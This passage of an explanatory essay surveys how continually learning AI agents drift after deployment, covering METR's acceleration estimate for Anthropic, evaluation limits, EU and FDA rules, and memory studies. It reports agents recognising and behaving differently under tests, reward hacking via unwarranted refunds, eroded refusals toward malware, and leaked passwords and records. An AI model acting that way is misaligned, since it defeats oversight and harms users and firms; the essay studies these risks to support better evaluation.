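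Forethought, a research organisation, adds that agents will need to learn better as research moves beyond what people have written about. Today's models learned how the transformer, the design behind most language models, works from millions of human-written posts and code files. If agents invent a replacement, little will have been written about it at first, and models need many more examples than people do. Forethought calls the resulting delay a "paradigm tax" and expects it to slow progress but not stop it.

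Forethought also expects agents to automate AI research before most other jobs. The agents would then discover how to learn as efficiently as people do, and use that method to learn other work from a few months of data. Patel finds this very implausible, because agents that can't learn as well as children can would have to solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He also points out that AI companies pay to train models in skills such as making PowerPoint slides, which would be pointless if they expected their agents to learn on the job soon.

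The best evidence on how much agents already speed up research comes from METR, which studied Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

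The estimate is uncertain. It relies partly on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR estimates that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

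METR's tentative estimate is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it below half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli argues that a company with faster researchers would also buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a model in which

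software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Research labour here includes work by people and AI. Doubling both inputs would double progress, but doubling labour alone would increase it by only 46%. Even on Tadepalli's estimate, AI would account for a substantial part of the acceleration.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure to estimate how much faster the researchers must be. Progress doesn't come only from better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace might require finding better algorithms two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. New ideas get harder to find, so she settles on roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. Cotra stresses that her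 estimate is very uncertain, and it would be lower if experiment compute had grown as Tadepalli suggests.

All this happened with people still involved and without agents that learn on the job as people do. So METR's findings show how much a developer can gain from better research agents, but not that these gains require continual learning or unattended work.

That could change as the agents get faster, because the remaining human work will hold them back more. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes a similar point about faster coding, which can increase total output only so far if other work is a strict bottleneck. If a person has to do a share h of the original work and agents do the rest s times as fast, the overall speed-up is:

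1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If agents work 100 times as fast as people, reducing the human share of the work from 10% to 1% raises the overall speed-up from about 9 times to about 50. Removing the last minute of human attention from an invoice was worth only a dollar, but in a race between AI companies, removing the last few hours of human work could be worth more than all the hours that agents have already saved. These gains assume that agents have to wait for people. A person who watches while they keep working would slow them down much less, so even companies in a race have a reason to move people onto the loop before removing them.

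### Reasons to keep people involved

The fourth premise, that whoever can run agents unattended will do so, is too strong for payments. For a firm that cares only about money, checking a payment is worthwhile if

p × d × L > r

where p is the chance that the payment is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake, L is the loss if nobody does, and r is the cost of the check. Suppose one payment in a thousand is wrong, a check costs $1, and a careful clerk catches half of the mistakes. Checking is then worthwhile for potential losses above $2,000. If she catches only 13.6%, the share of testers who stopped the dangerous command in Anthropic's trial, the threshold rises to about $7,400. If the agent also becomes ten times as reliable, it rises to about $74,000.

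So the firm would probably drop human checks on small payments first and keep them on large ones. The formula also explains why poor supervision tends to disappear. A firm gains little by paying reviewers who rarely catch anything, although it could improve the review instead of dropping it.

Liability can change this calculation. If a mistake mainly hurts other people, as it did when Michigan's system wrongly accused people of fraud, the organisation may ignore much of the loss unless a court makes it pay. But liability alone doesn't guarantee that anyone will check each action, because the organisation could instead buy insurance or test the agent more thoroughly. Some laws require human involvement more directly.

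Customers may insist on a person too. A supplier with an unpaid invoice may want somebody to call, and a bank may want to know who agreed to a large transfer. These demands seem more likely to keep a person available to contact than to keep one checking each action, and customers may stop asking for a person once they get used to agents that work well.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls it somewhat unlikely that AI developers will publicly release agents that learn through unbounded updates humans can't read, especially if agents with readable notes can do most white-collar work. Developers might keep the riskier agents mostly internal, give a few trusted partners access, and regularly release tested snapshots to everyone else. This would restrict how agents learn, but customers could still run the released versions unattended.

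### Competition

Competition makes it harder to act on these reasons. A firm that stops checking payments saves money immediately, while the fraud a check would have caught may not happen for years. Until then, competitors that keep checking have higher costs and no visible benefit. Developers face similar pressure. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that open-source agents with unbounded updates will appear once continual learning is widespread. If these agents are much more capable, companies that had intended to keep such agents internal may release them too.

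Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry in September to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Linford reports that Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90% of its new code. The two are compatible, since a company may want everyone to slow down but think that stopping alone would only help its rivals. But they suggest that one company's concern may not be enough to keep people involved.

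Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. It applies when AI has doubled the pace of progress or the company expects it to. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not doubled the pace. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that AI had done so, and METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models in use that July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

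AI companies therefore have the strongest case for removing people from the loop, and they might also keep their least predictable learning agents in-house. Customers and suppliers would notice many of an invoice agent's mistakes, but they won't see what an AI company's research agents do. METR could look because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic could still decide how much of the evidence METR published.

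## Tests and laws that assume the system stays the same

A firm that stops checking individual payments has to rely more on the tests its agent passed before starting work. Tests passed in January are good evidence about the agent's behaviour in June only if the agent hasn't changed much in between.

This is close to true for a frozen model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an evaluation in which a developer gives a model to a government safety institute, the institute tests it and reports on it, and the developer then releases the same model. The report is useful because people get the model that the institute tested. Even then, they have to trust that the model hasn't changed, because developers disclose little about how often they update the models in their products.

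*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) separates two assumptions behind this procedure, that the system will respond next month as it does today and that it responds the same way to every user. Both hold for a frozen system. A learning agent's behaviour also depends on everything that has happened to that copy. If a vendor tests one invoice agent and sells it to a thousand firms, each firm may have a different agent within months.

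Filters and monitors can have the same problem, because developers tune them on the released version of the agent. They may flag things the agent has since learned to do correctly, or miss new kinds of mistakes.

### How CodeBot's test results expire

CodeBot, the Oxford initiative's hypothetical coding assistant, does well in its tests. It refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. It then learns from its users' reactions, and over six months the results could stop being true in several ways:

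- **Its abilities grow.** Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them.
- **Its refusals weaken.** Some users object to a refusal by explaining that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the updates reward whatever satisfies users, CodeBot learns to give in when people object.
- **It learns to recognise tests.** Formal wording and systematic questions come to signal an evaluation, and CodeBot behaves more cautiously when it detects them.

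Such drift can happen without an attacker, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points out that malicious users could also cause it by feeding a model harmful data.

CodeBot is a thought experiment, but the weakening of its refusals is plausible. Cursor's Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions because its reward didn't penalise that, and a reward for satisfied users could similarly teach a model to refuse less. Evaluators would have the most trouble with a model that learned to recognise tests. A second test would probably reveal new abilities or weaker refusals, but its results would be misleading if the model behaved differently when tested.

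The AI researcher Stephanie Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, warns that models may adapt to tests that evaluators repeat, especially if the tests feed into what the models learn from. Evaluators can partly avoid this by testing a copy of the agent and then deleting the copy, so that the running agent never experiences the test. The running agent could still learn about the test, for instance by reading a published description.

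### What 300 clean probes show

Suppose the firm sends its invoice agent 300 fake emails, each asking it to change a supplier's bank details without the proper checks, and the agent refuses every time. If the agent would comply with a fraction p of such emails, and the results are independent, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The firm can therefore be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 1%. That may not be low enough, because if 200 such emails arrive over six months, a 1% rate would mean two successful frauds on average. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean probes.

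The result also applies only to the kind of email the firm tried. Three hundred rewordings of one message wouldn't be independent tests, and they would provide little evidence about how the agent would respond to a fraudster who phones first or writes to it for weeks.

The test result also applies only to the snapshot the firm tested. If the agent trains every night, the June version will have had about 180 more updates, and the firm can apply the result to that version only if it knows how much each update could raise the violation rate. If no update could raise the rate by more than 0.01 percentage points, the upper limit on the rate would grow from 1% to 2.8% over the six months. But nobody has a mature method for guaranteeing that no weight update will exceed such a limit.

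The firm could instead run the 300 probes every night, or 54,000 over six months. This may be affordable, but if the true rate stayed at 0.1%, the agent would still fail at least one probe on 26% of nights, so the firm would get about 47 false alarms. Pooling each week's results would help. The firm would expect about two violations a week at 0.1% and ten or eleven at 0.5%, so it would detect the change reliably, though up to a week late.

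The amount of testing needed grows quickly with more agents and more frequent updates. Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that updates every minute. That would produce 720,000 new versions a day, and checking each one for just one kind of violation with 300 probes would take 216 million probes. Some tests, such as those that check whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, need experts to spend days probing it and would be impossible to repeat at that rate.

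### Why months of memory are hard to reproduce

A vendor might try to avoid these problems by giving a test copy six months' worth of memory before release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* relays an objection from Alex Mallen, who writes about AI safety, that evaluators may be able to make a memory store of the right size, but that it is much harder to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that connect real memories.

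For example, the agent queries an invoice in January, and Harker's accounts department sends an irritated reply with a new contact name. The agent notes both the irritation and the name. In February it therefore writes to the new contact and asks fewer questions. As a result it misses a duplicate bill, which it notes in March. Each note depends on how people responded to the agent's earlier actions. A file of four hundred invented supplier rules would be just as long but would have no such history.

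Simulation can supply some of that history. An agent could get through 2,500 invoices much faster than real time if another model played the suppliers, much as Vending-Bench simulated a business. But the agent would be learning from simulated suppliers, who might be more patient or less devious than real ones. The firm could also wait until June and test a copy of the running agent with its actual memory. That test would be more realistic, but by then the agent would have been relying on that memory for months when paying suppliers.

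Evaluators also have to decide what kinds of history to test. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), which is mainly about people's long-term use of AI, suggests varying repetition, the order in which users disclose things, disagreement, changes of topic and the time between sessions. It also recommends that providers report which configuration they evaluated and which contexts they didn't test. For the invoice agent, evaluators could usefully send the same fraudulent request from a stranger and from a correspondent who had been friendly and honest for five months.

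### Safety measures that no longer come last

Developers normally do safety training near the end, then test the model and freeze it, so nothing it might learn later can undo that training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage. Developers lose this advantage if the model keeps learning on the job.

Learning on the job is in effect another phase of training, with success at the job as its objective. The essay compares this to how work can change people, such as when those who earn more for billing more hours become less honest about how they spend their time. The same weights also encode a model's abilities and its safety training, so learning that improves one can damage the other.

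Continual learning also weakens the filtering of training data. A developer can leave dangerous material, such as instructions for making a weapon, out of a model's training data. A frozen model can still read such material after release, but it can absorb only a limited amount through its context window, while a continual learner might absorb all of it. A filter on new learning would help, but a malicious user could supply the information one harmless-looking piece at a time. Filtering is easier when the agent learns by writing text, because the filter can check what the agent has kept as well as what it has read.

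A developer could repeat the safety work after each round of learning, so that it is again the last change made to the model before use. Cursor similarly tests each new version of Composer before release, though it tests for loss of ability. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests giving a learning model a small amount of training in its intended character every day before redeploying it. Chan argues that the main alignment training is too large and expensive to repeat continually. A short daily training session would cost much less, but nobody has shown that it would reliably restore what a model had lost. It would also be much more practical for a single shared model than for a thousand agents that have each learned different things.

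### Testing how an agent develops

Since evaluators can't thoroughly test every version, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the paths that agents take as they learn. They describe an agent by its capabilities, meaning what it can do, and its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. A trajectory is the way these change over time. Evaluators would work as follows:

1. They put many copies of the agent through long series of sessions. The inputs can come from a script or from simulated users who react to the agent, or the agent can choose its own.
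2. They give feedback after each round and let the agent learn from it as it would in real use.
3. At intervals, they switch off learning and run ordinary tests to see how the agent has changed.
4. They use the results to train a monitor that forecasts how an agent will change, given its current state and the inputs it is about to receive.

The earlier calculation also works for whole histories. If the vendor puts 200 copies of the invoice agent through six simulated months and none becomes easy to defraud, the vendor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of such histories would make the agent easy to defraud. This is better evidence of how the agent will behave in June than 300 probes in January, but only if the simulated histories resemble real ones.

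Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, reach a similar conclusion about robots that keep learning. They want evaluators to track how fast a robot adapts, how much it forgets, what the transition requires and how often it becomes less safe. They found no benchmark designed for this.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles that could defeat their own proposal. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible, as happens with the weather. If the difference between two agents grows exponentially at rate λ, a forecast is useful for roughly

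t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

where δ is the error in measuring the agent's starting state and Δ is the largest error that the evaluators can accept. Better measurement helps surprisingly little. If differences double every week, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten weeks.

The other obstacle is that an agent may settle into one of several stable patterns of behavior, depending on its early experience. An invoice agent that starts out suspicious might query more invoices, receive more hostile replies and record them as more reason for suspicion. Evaluators could confirm that this pattern exists from a single bad run, but they may never see one if every simulated run happens to start well. No number of good runs can rule the pattern out, and an attacker can search for the inputs that lead to it.

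No one knows how serious either obstacle is for real agents. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend measuring them in today's systems and designing agents to avoid them. One option is a contractive update rule, under which two agents with different pasts become more alike if they receive the same new inputs. This would make forecasting much easier, but if the influence of the past always fades, the agent will eventually lose January's lesson about Harker unless something reminds it. Developers might be able to apply the rule to an agent's propensities but not to its factual knowledge, if they can find a way to separate the two.

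Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which needs fewer resources and no fixed set of right answers. An evaluator changes a detail that shouldn't matter and checks that the behaviour stays the same. A self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even if the laws have changed since its release. The invoice agent should check new bank details just as carefully after a friendly email as after a curt one. Chan notes that researchers haven't yet applied such methods to continual learning, and doesn't expect them to be enough. An agent that had become equally careless about all emails would pass the invoice test.

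She also suggests that solving continual learning in the right way might avoid many of these problems, because a model that doesn't forget old knowledge might not forget its safety training either. That would help with CodeBot's weaker refusals, but it wouldn't stop CodeBot from learning to exploit vulnerabilities.

### When a test keeps its value

The case against one-off testing is much weaker for agents that learn only by writing text. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses cautious optimism that ordinary audits will be enough for these agents when their learning is sufficiently bounded, even if the audits don't simulate months of use.

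One reason is that the model stays the same and only the text in its context changes. Testers can try many possible notes before release, including malicious ones. If an agent learns by changing its weights, nobody can test the June model in January, because it doesn't exist yet. Text also makes later testing easier. In June, the firm can attach a copy of the current notes to the frozen model and run its 300 probes again. If the results are bad, it can delete the notes and return to the version it first tested.

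Pacchiardi and colleagues would still count an agent like this as a continual learner. Its notes influence what it retrieves and writes next, so bad habits can reinforce themselves. There are also far too many possible note files to test them all. Tests of what an agent can do will probably remain more reliable than tests of what it chooses to do, because one note can lead an agent to trust a fraudster but is unlikely to give it a difficult new skill.

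Today's products store nearly all their job-specific lessons as text, so CodeBot's problem is mostly a future one. A firm with a notes-based invoice agent can do much of the checking it needs by rerunning its old tests with the current notes.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk. Most of its demanding rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk, because paying suppliers isn't a listed purpose, but an agent that ranked job applicants would.

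Article 14 of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when something is wrong, and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely. Oversight measures should be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use.

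This duty becomes harder to meet if the system keeps learning, because its limits may change after the overseer has learned them. The Act does provide for such systems. The Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers of those that keep learning must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. For example, a recruitment system might learn from the careers of people it recommended but have no data on how the people it rejected would have done.

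The Commission's *Article 43* also requires a system that has had a "substantial modification" to go through a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. The Commission's *Recital 128* counts changes that may affect compliance and changes to the system's intended purpose as substantial modifications. But changes that result from continued learning don't count if the provider determined them in advance and covered them in the original assessment.

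This exception makes sense for a system that retrains once a year on a known kind of data. It's hard to see how it would work for an agent that learns from whatever happens at the office, because nobody can list beforehand what it will learn. A provider could write that the agent "will adapt to its user's needs", but that would permit almost anything. For most Annex III purposes, providers also carry out the assessment themselves, so there may be no outside body to object to a vague plan.

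Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, works through several cases for CERRE, a think tank whose corporate members include Apple and Microsoft. A retailer buys a system to screen applicants for entry-level jobs. Using it to judge existing staff for promotion and adding analysis of video recordings would probably be a substantial modification. It is less clear whether retraining the system on the past year's applications would count if its accuracy shifted slightly between demographic groups. The answer depends largely on what the original assessment anticipated, so providers have a reason to define its scope broadly.

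Another of Schnurr's cases involves a hospital that uses several AI systems. One estimates how risky an operation will be for a patient, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after surgery. The first system's provider then makes it more accurate for elderly patients in a planned update. But the alarm system's makers tested it with the old estimates, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Each system can stay within what its own assessment covered while the combination becomes less safe. The same could happen to agents that learn separately but use one another's work.

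General-purpose agents fit these rules even less well. They usually have no original conformity assessment to serve as a baseline for judging later changes. Schnurr also describes an agent that starts contributing to a high-risk purpose even though nobody deployed it for that purpose. The Act's rule on changes of purpose works poorly here because it depends on somebody having decided to change the purpose.

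None of the duties on high-risk systems fully applies yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The Omnibus also amended Article 43, but the Commission's online text doesn't yet include those amendments, so the details of the learning exception could differ. In June, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

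### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more developed version of the same idea. A manufacturer that significantly changes a device normally has to submit it for review again. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the original device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new submission.

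In guidance for AI devices finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers for a plan that describes the changes they intend to make, sets out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The plan can include automatic updates, and updates that differ from one hospital to another. The device must keep its intended use, and significant changes outside the plan generally need a new review.

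Suppose a program looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners. As the last step before releasing each new version to patients, the manufacturer would have to test that it still detects at least 90% of the strokes in a separate set of scans. The FDA has reviewed that test, though it hasn't seen the future versions.

The EU's exception for learning systems also relies on planning. However, the FDA reviews the plan, while many providers under the AI Act will assess their own. Medical devices in the EU often need an outside assessment, but Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* says it is unclear how the AI Act and the medical device rules apply to devices that keep learning.

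A plan like this works well for narrow tasks where experts can establish the right answers. A plan for the invoice agent could let it learn how suppliers number their invoices, forbid any change to how it checks bank details, and require 300 clean probes before each update takes effect. The firm would have to keep replacing the probes so that the agent didn't adapt to them. A useful plan for a general office assistant would be much harder to write, because both the changes and the tests would be hard to specify.

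### Whether a person has to approve each action

Neither the AI Act's general oversight duty nor the FDA's plans require a person to approve each action. Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system, which a person on the loop could do. An FDA plan authorises a range of changes to a device, though the device's instructions or ordinary medical practice may still require a doctor to approve each output.

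Article 14 has one rule that puts people in the loop. When a high-risk system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border control or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

In general, a provider could let a high-risk agent act without step-by-step approval and still comply with Article 14, as long as the people overseeing it understood what it could do and were able to stop it. If the agent kept learning, they would have to keep that understanding up to date. Other laws, such as data protection rules on automated decisions, can still require a person's involvement.

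## How accumulated experience changes an agent's behaviour

In March, the supplier Harker tells the firm that it has changed banks. The agent's instructions are to hold any payment to new bank details until the clerk has phoned the supplier. The clerk phones, confirms the new details, and tells the agent to pay at once because the invoice is overdue. The agent pays and writes a note saying that overdue Harker invoices with new bank details don't need to wait. Nobody has done anything wrong, but the note leaves out the phone call that made the payment safe.

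The firm's January tests can't show what the agent will do with that note in June. Three research groups have measured whether agents become less careful as they collect experience like this, and all three found that they can. The largest figures, though, come from tests the researchers built to provoke failures.

### Harmless memories in the wrong place

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that nobody is attacking and whose memories are all harmless when stored. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice keeps notes on patient A's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Months later, patient B, who also has diabetes, asks about medication, and the assistant uses A's records in its reply. The paper calls this temporal memory contamination, which happens when an agent stores information for a good reason and later causes harm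 by using it in a different task.

Counting an agent's failures over time wouldn't show whether memory caused them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran agents on 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The running total of violations climbed whether or not the agent had a memory, partly because the emails themselves became more sensitive as the company got into trouble. So in their main experiments they keep the questions the same and change only the memory:

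1. They feed the agent the first 200 messages of a stream and then freeze its memory.
2. They give it 40 set requests, called probes. The agent can read its memory but can't write to it, so one probe can't affect the next.
3. They give the same probes to the same model without any memory.
4. They reset the agent and start again with the first 400 messages, then 600, and so on.

A violation might be a leak of private information or a promise the agent has no authority to make. It counts as memory-induced only if an AI judge rates the response unsafe, the same judge rates the no-memory response safe, and the unsafe content matches something the agent retrieved. The violation rate after ℓ messages is

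q(ℓ) = (1/40) Σ U(x, ℓ)

where U is 1 if probe x produces a memory-induced violation and 0 if it doesn't.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight memory designs on message streams from an invented medical practice, an invented university registrar's office, and real Enron mailboxes.

| Stream and memory | Memory-induced violation rate |
|---|---|
| Invented offices, memory that searches its whole history | Rises to about 30–50% as messages accumulate |
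| Invented offices, memory that holds only recent messages | Often 10–20%, with little change |
| Enron mailboxes | About 5–15%, with a similar upward trend |

Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose harmless requests that had already caused at least one memory design to fail in a pilot run, and they warn against reading these results as estimates of how often agents fail in ordinary use. In a random sample of ordinary requests, the failure rate also rose with memory, but from a lower level.

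The judge was also too strict. A person who checked 855 pairs of responses found no memory-induced violations that the judge had missed, but accepted only 81 of the 161 it had reported. The person accepted 62% of the reports for the medical practice and 29% of those for the registrar's office. If those shares held throughout, a measured rate of 40% would mean an actual rate of about 25% at the practice and 12% at the registrar's office.

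Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's mistakes raise the rates equally at every length of exposure, so they can't create an upward trend. This is plausible for most of the mistakes. But the judge sometimes mistook a student's own records for somebody else's, and it can only make that mistake once the agent has those records to retrieve. Some of the rise could therefore come from the judge's mistakes.

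### Why a fuller memory causes more trouble

The trend mostly remained when the messages were shuffled into a random order, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order. However, one design that files memories in a tree did much better after a full shuffle.

Designs that searched widely had steeper increases, because an innocent request could bring up something from an unrelated case. Designs that stored summaries also tended to do worse. In one example, an agent had processed two emails promising severance pay, £15,000 to employee A and £25,000 to employee B. It summarised them as a range for European staff. When employee C asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email.

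In a separate experiment, Al-Tawaha and colleagues used a program instead of a judge to detect leaks. They put unique fake passwords in the files of OpenClaw and a similar agent, SecLaw, and the program searched the agents' replies, files and tool calls for them. In each of 20 tasks, the agent had a note it had written to itself, such as instructions for checking that a service was running, and following the note would expose a password. The researchers kept the note the same and surrounded it with 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of routine memories from other development work.

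Agents with longer memories exposed passwords more often in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest increase and Claude Haiku 4.5 the largest. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% (two of 20 tasks) on OpenClaw but reached 30% (six of 20) on SecLaw. No agent pointed out that its actions were unsafe.

The samples are small, but this is better evidence for an upward trend than the office experiments provide, because a program can reliably check whether a password appears in a file. The reason for the rise is less clear. A longer memory may draw the agent's attention away from safety instructions, or routine talk of settings and services may make handling passwords seem normal. The added memories were both long and full of settings, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. In either case, a note that the invoice agent treats with caution in March could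 become more dangerous by June without anyone editing it.

A case from the registrar's office is closer to payments. A student reports a grade and asks the agent to confirm that he may skip a course requirement. The agent retrieves an earlier approval and says it has approved the waiver and updated his records. It copies the course section, class times and registration deadline from the old message. Memory clearly supplied those details, but it may not have caused the unauthorised promise, because in the human check an agent without memory made the same promise in response to what looks like a very similar request.

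A harmful memory has to reach the agent's context before it can do damage, so a program can look for it before the agent replies. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built one that compares the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved memories. It caught 97% of memory-induced violations at the practice and 98% at the registrar's office. But judging by its other scores, roughly half of its warnings at the practice and 60% at the registrar's office were false alarms. That would be tolerable if a warning only made the agent answer again without its memory, but a nuisance if every warning went to the clerk.

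### Lessons that weaken refusals

An agent can also become more willing to do things it should refuse. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, that worked through a set of software repairs three times and wrote down strategies. The researchers then asked it for malicious programs, with those strategies in its context. In a second experiment, an optimiser spent 20 rounds looking for the sequence of steps that let a different agent, built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, solve the most coding problems.

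| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's notes | Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| The agent's notes | Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| The sequence of steps | Refused the request | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| The sequence of steps | Attack succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% |

In the new sequence of steps, which looks harmless, the model writes three answers and then combines them into a final one. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and when the request was for malware, the most detailed answer was often the most harmful.

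The drop in refusals is surprising because the notes came from ordinary repairs. It is less clear how much of the drop was due to learning. Shao and colleagues compared an agent with notes to one without, so other text about getting code to work might have had a similar effect. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate, but only to 66.9%.

Changing the weights also made models less safe. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves by inventing and solving coding problems, without any harmful material. All of them did worse on safety tests afterwards. When the team ran this kind of training themselves for 200 steps and tested the models every ten, safety declined gradually. One self-trained model gave safe answers 59.5% of the time, and an extra round of safety training raised that to only 62.75%, still below its original rate. Another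 agent, which learned to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

Several of these models were base versions, which developers haven't trained to act as assistants. They had less safety training to lose than commercial products do, so the size of the decline may be different in those products. But the results still weaken the assumption that safety training will survive as long as nobody feeds the model anything harmful.

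### The refund habit

Shao and colleagues also found a case of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. They simulated 100 conversations between a customer-service agent and its customers. After each one, a simulated customer rated the agent, and the rating went into the agent's memory. Every ten conversations, the researchers gave the agent ten test requests.

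The agent behaved steadily for the first 50 conversations. Then it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By the 60th conversation, it was acting as if refunds were the way to get high ratings, and its rate of unsafe decisions had jumped. This change was much faster than the gradual decline in the self-trained models, and the records linked it to a single incident.

The set-up made this lesson unusually easy to learn, because the agent's prompt listed how often each action had succeeded. A larger version of the test was even less like ordinary use, because the researchers wrote its 40 histories by hand and made a bad action look successful in each. The histories were for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Leading models of 2025 took the bad action in more than 60% of cases. In one case, the agent advised a user who had been shot to breathe deeply.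 When tested without the histories, none of the models did anything unsafe. The tests show that agents will follow a bad lesson from their memory, but they don't measure how often agents would learn one at work.

The invoice agent has similar incentives. Suppliers complain when it holds a payment and stop when it pays. If it prevents a fraud, probably nobody will thank it, because the firm may never find out that the email was false. An agent that learns from these reactions would get more evidence against checking bank details than for it, even if the checks are well worth doing.

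### When more history makes an agent safer

Experience sometimes makes agents more careful. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven open models 400 harmful requests, such as requests to commit fraud or look at private records, some at the start of a session and others after as many as 20 ordinary tasks. After 20 tasks, the share of harmful requests handled safely was higher for every model, by 9 to 52 percentage points. It rose from 5.7% to 57.8% for a small Llama model and from 82.9% to 91.8% for the safest model, a version of Gemma.

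The agents' different histories may explain why this result differs from the drop in refusals that Shao and colleagues found. Shao and colleagues' agent had a list of conclusions about how to succeed. The models that Sun and colleagues tested had seen a series of routine requests, such as checking a balance or listing files, but hadn't drawn any lessons from them. Most of these models were still safer than at the start when their own answers were replaced with random text, so the effect came mainly from the requests. Sun and colleagues suggest that a run of ordinary tasks brings out the model's trained behaviour as an agent.

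A plain record of past payments might therefore do the invoice agent less harm than rules it has drawn from them. The higher violation rates for memories that store summaries fit this idea, although no experiment has compared the two directly. Testing the agent in January with an empty context could also make it look worse than it will be after a morning's work. But Sun and colleagues ran their whole experiment within single sessions of at most 21 tasks, so it is weak evidence about the effect of six months of stored notes. An agent could also get better at refusing fraud and still give one patient's records to another, because the request for the records doesn't look suspicious.

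### A search for harmful lessons

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful lessons more systematically. Its test agent is a personal assistant with access to 89 files about a fictional person, including emails, calendars, finances and health records. The agent works through 48 sequences of tasks. In the early tasks, it gets feedback and can change either its instructions, how it manages its memory, or its tools. The researchers then switch off learning and give the same safety tests to the agent and to a copy that has never learned.

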